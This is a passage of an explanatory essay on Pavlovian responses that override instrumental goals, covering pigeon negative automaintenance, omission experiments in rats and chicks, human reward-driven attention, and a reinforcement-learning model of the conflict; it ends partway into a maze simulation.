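# Pavlovian misbehavior and hardwired responses that override instrumental goals

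## What is a Pavlovian response?

A hungry pigeon faces a small round key that lights up for six seconds. Grain then arrives, but only if the bird has not pecked the key. Most pigeons peck anyway, and some keep doing so for more than a thousand trials.

Psychologists call that peck a Pavlovian response: an action of a fixed, largely innate form, such as approaching, pecking, withdrawing or freezing, that a cue triggers because it predicts something good or bad, regardless of what the action achieves. Williams and Williams published the pigeon experiment in 1969, and the arrangement in which pecking cancels the food is now called negative automaintenance. The word "Pavlovian" comes from the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs came to salivate at signals for food. For a long time, many psychologists thought this kind of learning applied to little more than salivation. The American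 behaviorist B. F. Skinner thought it mainly involved glands and smooth muscle, and he studied what he regarded as a separate kind of learning using two model actions, the pigeon's key peck and the rat's lever press. Lewon and Domjan (2026) point out in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* that both actions turned out to be trainable by Pavlov's method.

### Two procedures that overlap

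In a Pavlovian procedure, a cue comes before an outcome, and the outcome arrives regardless of what the animal does. After a bell rings, a dog gets meat whether it salivates, barks or looks away. In an instrumental procedure (often called "operant"), the outcome depends on an action. For example, a rat gets a food pellet only if it presses a lever. In *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006) describe this as a difference in contingency, meaning what the outcome depends on.

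In *Corticostriatal Intrusions*, Balleine describes the contingency between an instrumental action and its outcome with two probabilities, p(O|A) when the animal performs the action and p(O|no A) when it does not. The action makes the outcome more likely if p(O|A) is larger, and less likely if p(O|no A) is larger. If the two are equal, the action makes no difference. This is the case in a Pavlovian procedure, where the outcome is more likely after the cue than without it, but equally likely whatever the animal does. For the pigeon at the start, p(O|peck) is 0 and p(O|no peck) is 1, so pecking prevents the outcome.

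These definitions describe what an experimenter arranges, and behavior does not divide so neatly. Every time a rat presses a lever and gets food, it also sees the lever just before the food arrives, and it can learn that connection too. Lewon and Domjan argue that no experimental design can remove this overlap. An experimenter can keep food from rewarding a Pavlovian response by canceling the food whenever the animal makes that response. But an experimenter cannot remove Pavlovian cues from instrumental training, because an action always happens somewhere, in the presence of something. Some researchers tried to remove distinctive cues by having rats push the same rod to the left or to the right, but left and right are themselves places, so the cues remained.

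A movement's appearance does not always show which kind of learning produced it. Schwartz and Williams (1972), in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, found that pigeons make both short and long pecks. When the researchers changed which pecks earned food, the frequency of long pecks changed but the frequency of short pecks did not. They proposed that short pecks come from the bird's normal feeding pattern, while consequences control long ones. A bird's pecks at a single key may therefore look the same to an onlooker but have different causes, which is a good reason to define a Pavlovian response by what controls it rather than by how it looks.

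### A learned trigger for an unlearned movement

The prediction an animal has learned, the form of the movement it makes, and the value of the outcome to it are easy to confuse. A chick may learn that a green light means food. It then pecks the light, a movement it did not have to learn. The food's value to the chick is separate from both the prediction and the pecking.

The experiment that best separates these is Woodruff and Starr (1978), *Autoshaping of initial feeding and drinking reactions in newly hatched chicks*. They raised chicks by hand, putting wet mash and water into their beaks in the dark, so the birds could never peck at food or dip their beaks in water. In training, a key lit up in one color for six seconds, and then an experimenter lifted the chick out of the box and put a little food in its beak. Another color led to the same handling without the food. If the chick touched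 the key that signaled food, it got no food on that trial, so pecking could not earn anything. Each of the four chicks in this group began to peck the key after 11 to 21 pairings, and they scratched at the bedding below it as chickens do when they feed. Four other chicks got water instead of food. They stretched their necks out slowly, kept their beaks on the key and made scooping or nibbling motions, which is how chicks drink. Over the whole experiment, the food group made 137 pecks and 3 drinking motions at its key, while the water group made 5 pecks and 142 drinking motions.

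The groups were tiny, and the water chicks grew weak partway through. The experimenters then let them peck at dry mash in their home box, so those birds had some practice at pecking just before they began to respond to the key. But they responded with drinking movements, and they had no practice at drinking.

In the knee jerk, both the trigger and the response are built in. A tap below the kneecap stretches a tendon and the leg kicks, without any learning or expectation. The chick's response is also built in, but its trigger is learned, since a colored light means nothing in particular to a bird a few days old. The chicks also had a true reflex, which was to swallow and fidget a little when food or water was placed in the beak. But they responded to the key by walking up to it and pecking. If Pavlovian learning merely transferred an existing reflex to a new stimulus, as Skinner supposed,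 they would have sat in front of the key and swallowed. Woodruff and Starr call the process they observed "learned release", in which the outcome readies a whole innate pattern of behavior and learning determines which object triggers it.

A third group of chicks got grains of sand. The light predicted sand as reliably as it predicted food for the first group, but none of these chicks ever approached the light. Woodruff and Starr's explanation is that the feel of sand in the mouth does not mark it as something that matters to a chick. A reliable prediction therefore produces the response only if the thing predicted is good or bad for the animal.

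The form of the movement depends surprisingly little on what the animal needs most at the moment. Jenkins and Moore (1973), in *The Form of the Auto-Shaped Response with Food or Water Reinforcers*, filmed pigeons and found that they pecked a lit key as if eating when it signaled grain and as if drinking when it signaled water. They then made pigeons both hungry and thirsty and presented one light for food and another for water, in random order. Most birds switched between the two movements according to the light. When the experimenters changed which need was dominant, the form of the response did not immediately change with it. The resemblance to eating and drinking was a little less clear in later measurements. Lamon and Zeigler (1988), in *Control of pecking response form in the pigeon*, recorded the force and duration of pecks, the closing of the eyes and the opening of the beak, and found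 that only beak opening reliably distinguished the two kinds of response.

Pavlovian responses are fixed in the sense that an animal has a small stock of ready-made movements, and the one it makes depends on both the outcome and the cue. Lewon and Domjan describe rats that licked and gnawed a lever when it signaled food but sniffed and pawed it when it signaled pleasant electrical stimulation of the brain. Rats approached a light that signaled food (sign tracking), but when the signal was a clicking sound, which offers little to approach, they went to the food cup (goal tracking). The animal does not invent a new movement to suit the circumstances, and this inflexibility puts the pigeon at a disadvantage.

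Dayan and colleagues suggest that the Pavlovian and instrumental systems can assign the same value to the same food and the same light, and differ only in the actions they direct at them. For instance, animals will learn to press a lever just to turn on a light that has been paired with food. Instrumental control produces the lever press, and Pavlovian control then makes the animal approach the light. The pigeon may therefore peck without any part of it wanting the wrong thing, because the two systems can produce conflicting actions even when they assign the same values.

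### Goal-directed and habitual control

Instrumental actions can be goal-directed or habitual. An animal takes a goal-directed action because it expects a certain outcome and currently wants it. Dayan and colleagues treat this as searching a model of the task to predict what each action will lead to. When acting from habit, the animal instead uses stored values built up from past reward and does not look ahead. Habits form slowly but take little computation to use, so a person can drive a familiar road while thinking about something else. In Balleine's example, the driver then notices a police car in the mirror and immediately starts driving deliberately.

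To tell the two apart, researchers change the value of the outcome and see whether the action changes too, a method called outcome devaluation. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained each mouse to press a lever for either a chocolate or a vanilla drink. One group had two days on the main schedule, where a press produced a drink only after an unpredictable wait averaging 30 seconds, and the other group had seven. Before one test, each mouse had 45 minutes to drink its fill of the flavor it had been working for. Before another, it could drink its fill of the other flavor. The mouse was therefore about equally full both times, and only its appetite for the flavor it had worked for differed. The lever produced nothing during the ten-minute tests, so the mouse couldn't learn by tasting the drink that pressing no longer brought anything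 it liked. It had to work this out from what it already knew.

The briefly trained mice pressed much less for the flavor they had just had their fill of. The overtrained mice pressed about as much in both tests, as expected of a habit. When the researchers inhibited neurons in the dorsolateral striatum, a deep brain region that habits depend on, overtrained mice took the devaluation into account again.

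How much practice it takes to form a habit is less settled than this result suggests. In *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity* (2019), rats practiced a sequence of actions for 20 or 60 days. On a global measure, both groups still adjusted when the reward lost its value, although the time they took to start and finish the sequence changed differently in the two groups. Smooth, automatic performance is therefore weak evidence of habit without a devaluation test.

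A habit can look much like a Pavlovian response, since a cue triggers both and neither requires the animal to think about consequences, but the two have different histories. The overtrained mouse presses because pressing was rewarded in the past. If the pigeon has worked under the canceling rule from the start, its pecks have never been followed by food at the end of the trial, so no past reward could have made pecking a habit.

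### Why animals have ready-made responses

When pecking doesn't cancel the food, the same peck looks sensible. Brown and Jenkins ran this version of the experiment in 1968, and Williams and Williams then modified it. Experimenters at the time routinely trained pigeons to peck by "shaping", a preliminary phase in which they rewarded the birds for getting closer and closer to the key. Brown and Jenkins wanted to know whether the birds could do without it. They lit the key, delivered grain when the light ended, and required nothing of the bird. Lewon and Domjan report that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. The procedure became known as autoshaping because the birds in effect shaped themselves.

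The grain could have accidentally rewarded later pecks, since food often followed them, but accidental reward cannot explain the first peck, so Brown and Jenkins focused on when that peck came. Birds that got the food before the light, or got the two at unrelated times, did not reliably start pecking.

Autoshaping is also fast. Dayan and colleagues note that it produces reliable pecking sooner than the instrumental procedure of giving food only when the bird pecks. According to *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014), Brown and Jenkins found that it worked better than other training methods for getting animals to engage with objects such as levers and chains. Instrumental learning is slower because an animal must try an action at least once before it can learn from the consequences, and a hungry chick that had to discover pecking by trial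 and error would lose time it may not have. The argument is stronger for danger, though here it is only an argument, since an animal that had to learn by trial and error how to respond to a hawk would probably be killed before it learned.

Hardwired responses also tend to be right. Woodruff and Starr observe that outside the laboratory, the sight and taste of a grain belong to the same object. Whatever predicts food at a distance is usually the food itself, and a chick gets fed by pecking at it. An experimenter can separate the two by putting the signal on a wall and the food somewhere else. Dayan and colleagues therefore expect evolution to have given Pavlovian responses considerable weight against instrumental learning, as a simple form of control that is reliable on average but occasionally harmful. They say "presumably" when they appeal to evolution, which is fair because the experiments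 show that the responses are innate and often useful, but not what selected for them.

Designers of a brain-like AGI might be able to make the same trade-off. This hypothetical general AI would learn and be motivated by principles like those of the brain. It would also have some counterpart to the parts of the brain that do not learn from scratch, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem. Fixed responses built into such a system might dependably stop a harmful action whatever the system's plan, or they might be biases that its planning learned to work around. Nobody has built such a system, so the only available evidence is from animals, people and small artificial agents, and anything beyond that evidence has to rest on argument.

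## Do animals keep responding when it costs them the reward?

Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertising, described in 1961 how some of their training had gone wrong. A raccoon learned to drop coins into a metal box for food. It did well at first, but then began holding on to the coins and rubbing them together, even though it got no food while doing so. Pigs learned to carry wooden coins to a large piggy bank, but after some weeks they kept dropping the coins on the way and rooting at them. The Brelands called this "instinctive drift" because the animals gradually shifted from the action that earned food to the movements their species uses on food. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) counted instinctive drift, along with autoshaping, among the anomalies facing learning theory. They argued that a theory needs to explain both what a situation makes an animal do before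 any reward arrives and how reward then eliminates some of that behavior.

Lesaint and colleagues class the behavior of the Brelands' animals, like that of the pigeon that loses its grain by pecking, as a possible conflict between Pavlovian and instrumental control. On this reading, the coins had come to predict food, so the animals treated them a little like food. But the raccoon had also eaten many times shortly after handling a coin, and those meals could have accidentally rewarded the handling. To rule that out, an experimenter has to make sure food never follows the response.

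An omission schedule cancels the reward on any trial in which the animal makes a specified response to the cue. Sheffield introduced the method in 1965 with dogs that salivated at a signal for food. If they salivated because food had rewarded them for it, canceling the food each time should have prevented the habit. Lewon and Domjan report that the dogs came to salivate anyway, and one of them, Vicki, persisted through 800 trials. However, dogs may be unable to hold back saliva. Pecking is a better test, since pigeons readily learn to peck or not to peck when food depends on it.

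On an omission schedule, continued responding is easier to interpret than a decline. The animal is rewarded only when it holds back, so any responding that continues must have another source, and the obvious candidate is the pairing of cue and food. A decline is harder to interpret because each response also cancels the food on that trial, so the cue and food are paired less often. If a pigeon pecks on half the trials, food follows the light only half the time, and its pecking might weaken for that reason alone, even if the bird never learned that pecking cancels the food.

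### Four experiments with pigeons

In Williams and Williams's first experiment, a peck turned off the key light at once and canceled the grain for that trial. Ten of the thirteen pigeons had this rule from the first trial, so grain had never rewarded their pecks. Lewon and Domjan report that all ten began to peck and nine kept pecking. The other three had first received grain for pecking. When pecks began to cancel the grain instead, these three pecked slightly less but continued for more than 1,000 trials.

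The birds did not peck on every trial. *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* (Schwartz, 1972) gives a comparison in which ten of the 13 pecked on fewer than 47% of trials, so most of them still collected more than half the grain on offer. One pigeon, P19, collected more than 90%. "Persistence" here means a lasting tendency to peck despite losing grain, which varied widely between birds, and not a complete failure to hold back.

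The second experiment, a control, confirmed that pigeons would peck a key light only if it was paired with grain at least some of the time.

The third experiment added a second key that lit up and went dark with the first, but pecking it had no effect on the grain. The pigeons directed most of their pecks at this harmless key and got more to eat. The researchers then swapped the roles of the two keys without any signal, and the birds quickly switched to the key that was now harmless. So they could learn to avoid a particular key, even though they had not learned to stop pecking. They may not have understood the penalty, however. Lesaint and colleagues point out that grain could still follow a peck at the harmless key but never a peck at the penalized one, so the harmless key may have become the more attractive signal.

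The fourth experiment tested what makes a good substitute for the penalized key. It added a key that was always lit and changed position after each trial. Pecking this key also had no effect. The researchers offered the three kinds of key in various combinations. Each kind attracted pecks when it was the only one available, although some pigeons ignored the always-lit key. When that key and the penalized key were both available, the birds pecked the penalized one. Only the harmless key that lit up shortly before food drew them away from it. The pigeons went for whichever light was most closely tied to the arrival of grain, so they were evidently not just satisfying an urge to peck something.

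### Does the penalty register at all?

When a peck cancels the grain, it penalizes the bird and also weakens the pairing between key and food. To test whether pigeons are sensitive to the penalty itself, Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* (1972), gave each of eight birds two kinds of trial. A peck canceled the grain on red-key trials but made no difference on white-key trials. Grain came as often on white-key trials as the same bird had obtained it on red-key trials, an arrangement called yoking. The two colors therefore predicted food about equally well, and the main difference between them was the penalty. The pigeons pecked the red key less than the white one, but they did not stop pecking it.

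Schwartz and Williams's measurements of peck duration help explain this mixture. Almost all pecks under omission lasted less than 20 milliseconds, while pecks generally lasted two to five times as long when pecking earned food. A bird's first pecks were short under every procedure. If consequences control only the long pecks, as they proposed, omission may eliminate those and leave the short ones that are part of feeding. The separation cannot be perfect, though, because the penalty did reduce pecking at the red key.

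A rival explanation would undermine the whole argument from omission. In Williams and Williams's procedure, a peck immediately turned off the light. On trials without a peck, the light went off just as the grain arrived, so darkness could have become a small reward in its own right, and pecking would have produced it. This explanation also predicts the waxing and waning of pecking that Williams and Williams saw. When a bird pecks a lot, darkness no longer goes with food and loses its value, so pecking subsides. Darkness then goes with food again, and pecking recovers.

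Schwartz tested whether darkness was rewarding the pecks, using four pigeons that had never been in an experiment. On trials without a peck, the key now stayed lit throughout the four seconds of access to grain, so darkness came at the end of the meal and, if it had any effect, should have been unpleasant. For two of the birds, a peck still switched the light off. For the other two, the light stayed on for the full six seconds whether or not they pecked. The first pair pecked on 50% and 47% of trials, and the second pair on 66% and 65%. If darkness had been the reward, pecking should have fallen well below the level in the original experiment, but it was higher than in most of the original birds.

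Four birds is a small sample, but the effect was large and the opposite of what the rival account predicts. Hursh and colleagues reported some evidence for that account in 1974. According to a summary by the Behaviorist Book Club, a website on behavior analysis, they delivered grain to eight pigeons every minute beside a lit key. Most never pecked, and two pecked a little, but only when the light turned off. However, the key was lit nearly all the time and went dark only briefly after each delivery, so it was a poor signal for food, much like the always-lit key that Williams and Williams's birds neglected. The absence of pecking is therefore not very surprising.

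### Why some pigeons stop

Other researchers have found much less persistence. In *Responding Under Positive and Negative Response Contingencies in Pigeons and Crows*, Powell and Kelly (1976) compared what birds did when they had to peck a briefly lit key to get food and when pecking it prevented food. Six of the eight pigeons nearly stopped pecking when it prevented food.

The strongest challenge came thirty-seven years after the original experiment, in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen, 2006). Sanabria and colleagues gave 12 pigeons 17 to 27 sessions of omission training. Before this, some had 14 to 16 sessions in which the light led to food whatever they did, others had 168 to 237 such sessions, and a third group had 4 to 10 sessions in which they earned food by pecking. Pecking nearly disappeared in all three conditions, falling to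 an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. In a model fitted to the decline, the final rates were close to the rate at which pigeons peck a key without any training. Lesaint and colleagues add that, in the 2006 analysis, the remaining pecking did not differ significantly from pecking after extinction, in which the light no longer predicts food.

The results may disagree partly because the experiments measured pecking differently. In Williams and Williams's experiment, the light went off at the first peck, so they could count at most one peck per trial. In the 2006 experiment, the light stayed on for a fixed time and a bird could peck repeatedly. If the 1.3 pecks a minute refer to time with the light on, a six-second light would give 0.13 pecks per trial, so the birds could have lost at most 13% of their grain on average. That is still far below the 47% to 66% in Schwartz's experiment, so the difference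 in units does not remove the disagreement.

The fixed light alone is not a promising explanation either, since Schwartz's two most persistent birds had a fixed light. Leaving the light on during the meal may have strengthened their pecking. Earlier training seems no more promising, because Sanabria and colleagues got the same result after short and long exposure, and the three trained birds in Williams and Williams's study kept pecking.

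Lesaint and colleagues suggest that the pigeons in the two experiments differed. Even with the same cue, some rats are mainly sign trackers and others mainly goal trackers. If pigeons differ in the same way, Williams and Williams may have had mostly sign trackers, with P19 as an exception, and Sanabria and colleagues mostly goal trackers. A computer model with a different setting for each kind of bird roughly reproduced both sets of results. Chance alone is unlikely to have given the two laboratories such different birds, so this account also needs some difference in breeding, housing or training. Breeding is plausible because stocks can differ greatly. For example, Townsend, Amaya and colleagues (2023), in *Nucleus accumbens core acetylcholine receptors modulate the balance of flexible and inflexible*, used a stock of rats in which nearly every animal becomes a sign tracker. But nobody sorted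 the pigeons in the two experiments beforehand, so the explanation remains a guess, though it fits the results.

### Rats that stop pressing but keep sniffing

Experiments with rats point to another possible reason for the disagreement. In the usual version, a lever slides into the cage for some seconds before food arrives, and pressing it cancels the food. Lewon and Domjan report that Atnip's rats came to press the lever even though pressing canceled the food. But in 1976 Locurto and colleagues found that contacts with the lever fell about as low as in rats for which the lever and food were unrelated. They concluded that omission did not maintain the response. Guinea pigs also touched a lever much less once touching it canceled their food, according to an abstract reproduced by the Behaviorist Book Club.

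All these results depend on counting contacts or presses. Chang and Smith, in *An omission procedure reorganizes the microstructure of sign-tracking while preserving incentive salience* (2016), also filmed the animals. Ten rats first learned over 12 sessions that a lever, present for ten seconds, signaled sugar water. For the next 12 days, pressing the lever canceled the sugar water for five of them. Each of the other five received rewards on the same schedule as one of these rats, regardless of its own behavior.

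The penalty had a large effect on the automatic count of presses, which fell by 71% in the omission group and 22% in the yoked group. The researchers then scored the videos by hand for everything the rats did toward the lever, including turning to it, sniffing, touching, grabbing and biting. This broader measure fell almost equally, by 41% in the omission group and 40% in the yoked group.

The penalized rats had changed how they dealt with the lever. Before omission, bites made up 77% of their lever-directed behavior, and afterwards only 17%. Sniffing rose from nothing to 27%, and turning toward the lever from 5% to 25%. While the lever was out, they spent only about an eighth of the time at the food cup, though they could have waited there. The rats had largely dropped the part of the response that lost them sugar water, but the lever attracted them as before. The percentages are rough because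 each group had only five animals. Chang and Smith also point out that they never penalized the approach itself, so this experiment can't show whether rats would have given that up too.

Townsend and colleagues saw the same gentler form of sign tracking in their rats under omission. Townsend and Smith then compared omission directly with extinction in the 2025 paper *Behavioral microanalyses refine sign-tracking characterization and uncover different response dynamics*. They found that lever presses declined in much the same way whether pressing canceled the food or the food stopped coming. Video showed that rats under extinction lost interest in the lever altogether, while many under omission kept sniffing and even biting it. Presses were a poor measure of sign tracking even before the rules changed. One rat hardly ever pressed the lever and never went to the food cup while the lever was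 out, so it appeared from the automatic record to have learned nothing, but the video showed it turning to the lever, sniffing it and touching it lightly.

This matters for interpreting the 2006 pigeon study, in which key pecks fell to about the level expected after extinction, as did the rats' lever presses. The switch behind a key doesn't record a pigeon that walks up to the light without pecking, or one that pecks the wall beside it. The low counts show that the birds had mostly stopped making the response that lost them the reward, which is a success for instrumental learning, but the light may still have attracted them.

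### A food cup that runs away

Omission schedules penalize a movement at the end of an approach, but Hershberger built an apparatus in which the approach itself was the wrong response. The work came from a doctoral dissertation of the early 1960s, before anyone had described autoshaping, and the full paper, *An approach through the looking-glass*, appeared much later (Hershberger, 1986). The title refers to the Lewis Carroll story in which Alice has to walk away from things to reach them.

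The experiment used 40 hungry chicks that lived in small cages, which were dark except for five minutes in every hour, so they had little experience of walking around. They first learned to eat from a cup in a narrow alley nearly two and a half meters long. In the tests, light-sensitive cells tracked the chick's shadow, and a motor with cords and pulleys moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. The cup moved twice as far as the chick for half of them, and half as far for the rest.

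Suppose the cup is at distance d and the chick walks a distance s toward it. If the cup moves twice as far in the same direction, the new gap is d + s, so each step forward puts the food one step farther away. The chick can reach the food only by walking away from the cup, which catches up from behind once the chick has gone a distance d. If the cup moves half as far as the chick, the new gap is d − s/2, so walking toward the food works, but the chick has to walk twice the usual distance.

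In each group of 20, only the cup moved for ten chicks, while all the visible surroundings moved with it for the other ten. Every chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with one minute per trial to reach the food. Chicks started as little as 7.6 centimeters from the cup.

| What moved | Cup moved twice as far as the chick | Cup moved half as far as the chick |
|---|---|---|
| Cup and all visible surroundings | 22% of trials successful | 94% |
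| Cup only | 35% | 99% |

The chicks in the left-hand column were fast and strong enough to reach food. Some chased the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. At the end, Hershberger switched the tracking off and gave every chick ten trials with a stationary cup, and these chicks reached it on at least 97% of them. The high scores in the right-hand column also show that chicks had little trouble with a moving cup, or even moving surroundings, as long as walking toward the food brought it nearer.

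When everything moved, five of the ten chicks never got beyond the nearest starting position and reached the food less than once a day on average. For the chicks for which only the cup moved, a piece of glitter tape on the wall marked the spot where they and the cup would meet. They learned to walk to the tape, turn and eat. With practice, they began to turn too early, saw the cup and chased it away, so every chick in this group first improved and then got worse. Hershberger suggested that the cup became more tempting the closer it came, until the pull of the tape and the food balanced somewhere in between.

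Everything moved for Chick No. 3 too, yet it succeeded on all but 6 of its last 60 trials. It stretched its neck, faced the side wall and stepped sideways without looking at the cup until the tape above the cup was straight ahead, then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head in the wrong place, the sight of the cup set it chasing like the others, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping.

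Hershberger explained the chicks' behavior using William Powers's theory, which the experiment was designed to test, rather than as Pavlovian. In this theory, an animal acts to bring about a perception, here the sight of food growing larger, and its muscles automatically correct any difference between what it intends to see and what it sees. Reversing the effect of walking makes each correction increase the error, which prompts further correction. Later researchers, including Lesaint and colleagues, listed the chicks with the Brelands' animals as possible cases of Pavlovian control winning over instrumental control. The experiment can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, since both predict that a chick will run at food it is looking at. It is also a weaker test than omission in one respect, because chicks sometimes grabbed food as the cup moved away, which may have rewarded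 the chase.

### People who look at the wrong circle

Adults who understand the rule can still lose reward in a similar way, just by glancing at something. In *When goals conflict with values* (Le Pelley, Pearson and colleagues, 2015), people searched a display for a target while a distractor signaled how much they could win. Looking at the distractor never earned anything, and letting it capture their attention reduced their winnings. Distractors that signaled a large reward still drew people's attention and gaze more than those that signaled a small one.

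In *Prospective Distractor Information Reduces Reward-Related Attentional Capture*, Mahlberg, Pearson and colleagues (2024) used a task very close to the pigeon's. Thirty-five students saw a ring of six shapes, a diamond and five circles, and had to move their eyes straight to the diamond. On most trials one circle was blue or orange and the other shapes were gray. The circle's color showed whether a quick look at the diamond would earn 500 points or 10, and points were worth money. If students looked at the colored circle at all, they earned nothing on that trial. The researchers told them all this beforehand and checked that they had understood.

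A bright circle among gray shapes attracts the eye even without a reward, so the evidence for an effect of reward comes from comparing the two colors. They were similarly bright and equally informative, and the researchers swapped their meanings for half of the students. The students looked more often at the color that signaled 500 points, and so lost the reward on more of the valuable trials. As with the pigeon, habit is an unlikely explanation because looking at the color had never earned them anything. Researchers often call this effect a human form of sign tracking.

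Mahlberg and colleagues suspected that people look at the circle partly out of curiosity, because it shows which kind of trial has just begun. On half the trials, they therefore showed a message in advance, such as "Next trial: Blue circle!" The extra pull of the high-reward color nearly disappeared on these trials. A second experiment tested 185 people online and, instead of tracking their eyes, measured how much the colored circle slowed a key press. Advance notice again reduced the effect, whether it named the color or the size of the reward.

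Curiosity does not fully explain this result. If people look at the circle for information, notice should make them look less at both colors, but the students looked more often at the low-reward color when they knew it was coming. *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli* (2024) also draws on experiments in which such colors kept capturing attention after the rewards had ended, and attributes this to people's past experience of reward, not to the information the color currently provides. The two findings are compatible if past reward makes a color draw attention and a warning helps people resist it. That would fit the eye-tracking results on trials without a specific warning, where the high-reward color kept drawing extra attention through all six blocks, so the warnings on other trials had not weakened its effect. Motivation may matter too,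 since a 2025 study reports in its title that *Cueing distractors is effective when the incentive to suppress is high*.

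## How can a learner of values choose the losing action?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn from reward which actions to take. Neuroscientists use its algorithms to model animal learning, and the standard ones predict that a pigeon on an omission schedule will soon stop pecking.

One of them, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. The pigeon has two actions, N for "no-go" (holding back) and G for "go" (pecking), and their estimates, qN and qG, both start at zero. Grain counts as a reward of 1 and no grain as 0. After each trial, the algorithm takes the action the bird chose and moves its estimate part of the way toward the reward r that followed:

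new qN = qN + η(r − qN)

The learning rate η sets how much of the difference between the reward and the current value the learner adds to that value. With η = 0.1, qN rises to 0.1 after the first grain, to 0.19 after the second, and gradually approaches 1. A peck never brings grain, so qG stays at 0.

A rule called softmax turns these estimates into a choice:

p(withhold) = σ(μ(qN − qG))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) converts any number into a probability. It maps 0 to one half, large positive numbers to nearly 1, and large negative numbers to nearly 0. The steepness μ sets how strongly the bird favors the better action. If μ = 5, a fully trained bird holds back with probability σ(5), or about 0.99.

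Careless choice, modeled as a low μ, cannot fully explain the pigeons' pecking. At μ = 0 the bird would choose at random and peck on half the trials, but two of Schwartz's pigeons pecked on about 65%. No value of μ can produce that rate while qN is higher than qG. A careless chooser would also be just as careless when pecking earned food, yet pigeons learn that task easily. Dayan and colleagues point out that the algorithm treats the two actions as arbitrary labels. It would learn equally well if the experimenter swapped which one earned grain, because nothing in it connects the prediction of food with pecking.

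### Adding an urge to peck

Dayan and colleagues make that connection with one more learned quantity, the state value v, which is the average reward that follows the light, whatever the bird does. It follows the same kind of rule as the action values, new v = v + η(r − v), but changes on every trial.

The model subtracts v from each action value, giving qN − v for holding back and qG − v for pecking. This difference is the action's "advantage", meaning how much better it is than what usually happens. Subtracting v from both values does not by itself affect the choice. The model then treats pecking as the Pavlovian action and adds a bonus equal to v to pecking but not to holding back, so the more food the light predicts, the stronger the urge to peck.

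The Pavlovian weight ω, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much this bonus counts against the advantages:

- strength of holding back = (1−ω)(qN − v)
- strength of pecking = (1−ω)(qG − v) + ωv

Softmax depends only on the difference between the two strengths. Taking the second from the first removes the v inside the brackets and leaves

p(withhold) = σ(μ((1−ω)(qN − qG) − ωv))

The term (1−ω)(qN − qG) is the instrumental advantage of holding back, and ωv is the urge to peck. The bird is the ordinary learner again at ω = 0, while its action values have no influence at ω = 1. The simulations keep ω fixed, although Dayan and colleagues suggest that experience might change it in real animals.

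A bird's first reward for holding back can make it more likely to peck. Before the first grain arrives, every value is zero and the bird holds back with probability 0.5. If it holds back and gets fed, both qN and v rise to 0.1 with η = 0.1. For a bird with ω = 0.8 and μ = 5, the weighted value of holding back is now 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the urge to peck is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the probability of holding back on the next trial falls to 0.43. For a bird with ω = 0.2, the same grain raises the probability to 0.57.

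If the experimenter instead required a peck to earn grain, the bonus would favor the rewarded action and speed up learning. In the model, the same bonus therefore explains why autoshaping trains pigeons quickly and why omission is so hard for them.

### Why success strengthens the urge

After long training, qN is close to 1 and qG is 0, but v keeps changing because it depends on how often the bird gets fed. The more often the bird has been fed, the stronger its urge to peck, which would lose it the next grain. For the bird with ω = 0.8 and μ = 5, a long run of holding back brings v near 1, so the urge to peck is 0.8 and the learned preference for holding back is only 0.2. It then holds back on the next trial with probability σ(−3), or about 0.05. If it has been pecking and going hungry for a long time, v is near 0, the urge has almost gone, and it holds back with probability σ(1), or about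 0.73.

Between these extremes is a point of balance. The bird gets grain only on trials when it holds back, so in the long run v equals the probability p of holding back. Putting v = p, qN = 1 and qG = 0 into the formula gives

p = σ(μ((1−ω) − ωp))

Solving this for p gives the following probabilities of holding back:

| Pavlovian weight ω | μ = 1 | μ = 5 | μ = 20 | Limit as μ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
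| 0 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

When ω is 2/3 and the bird holds back half the time, the case for holding back is 1/3 and the urge is 2/3 × 1/2, also 1/3. They cancel, so it doesn't matter how steep the choice rule is.

When ω is 0.8, a higher μ makes the bird do worse because it makes the bird follow the stronger tendency more consistently. At p = 0.5 that is the urge to peck, at 0.4 against 0.2 for holding back. As μ grows, the bird pecks more and gets less food, which weakens the urge until the two tendencies are equal, at 1−ω = ωp. The limit is therefore p = (1−ω)/ω, which is 0.25 for this bird. (When ω is 0.5 or less, the tendency to hold back is never weaker than the urge, and the limit is 1.) Larger rewards have the same effect as a higher μ because they multiply both qN and v.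 Doubling the grain would lower this bird's rate of holding back from 0.38 to about 0.34. The equation thus predicts that larger rewards should make the most persistent peckers hold back even less, which an experimenter could test directly.

The feedback may also explain why pecking rises and falls over time, as Williams and Williams saw. A lucky run of meals strengthens the urge to peck, pecking then cuts off the food, and the urge fades. Whether the behavior settles down depends on the learning rate.

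Dayan and colleagues use the pigeon as a teaching example and did not estimate ω for real birds. At μ = 5, the formula matches the pigeons that pecked on 65% of trials if ω is about 0.83, and a bird that collects 90% of its grain, slightly less than P19 did, if ω is about 0.3. But an experimenter cannot work out both ω and μ from a bird's overall success rate, because ω = 0 and μ = 2.2 would also give 90%, with no Pavlovian urge. Separating them would require knowing how consistently the same bird chooses when no Pavlovian response interferes.

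### A light in a maze

To show the same conflict in a longer sequence of choices, Dayan and colleagues simulated an agent in a maze of 8 by 12 squares, with food just inside an n-shaped fence. The agent moves one square at a time in any of four directions. Food T steps away is worth 0.9^T, so ten steps reduce its value to about 0.35. The agent starts with a route to the food from every square, so the simulation involves no learning.

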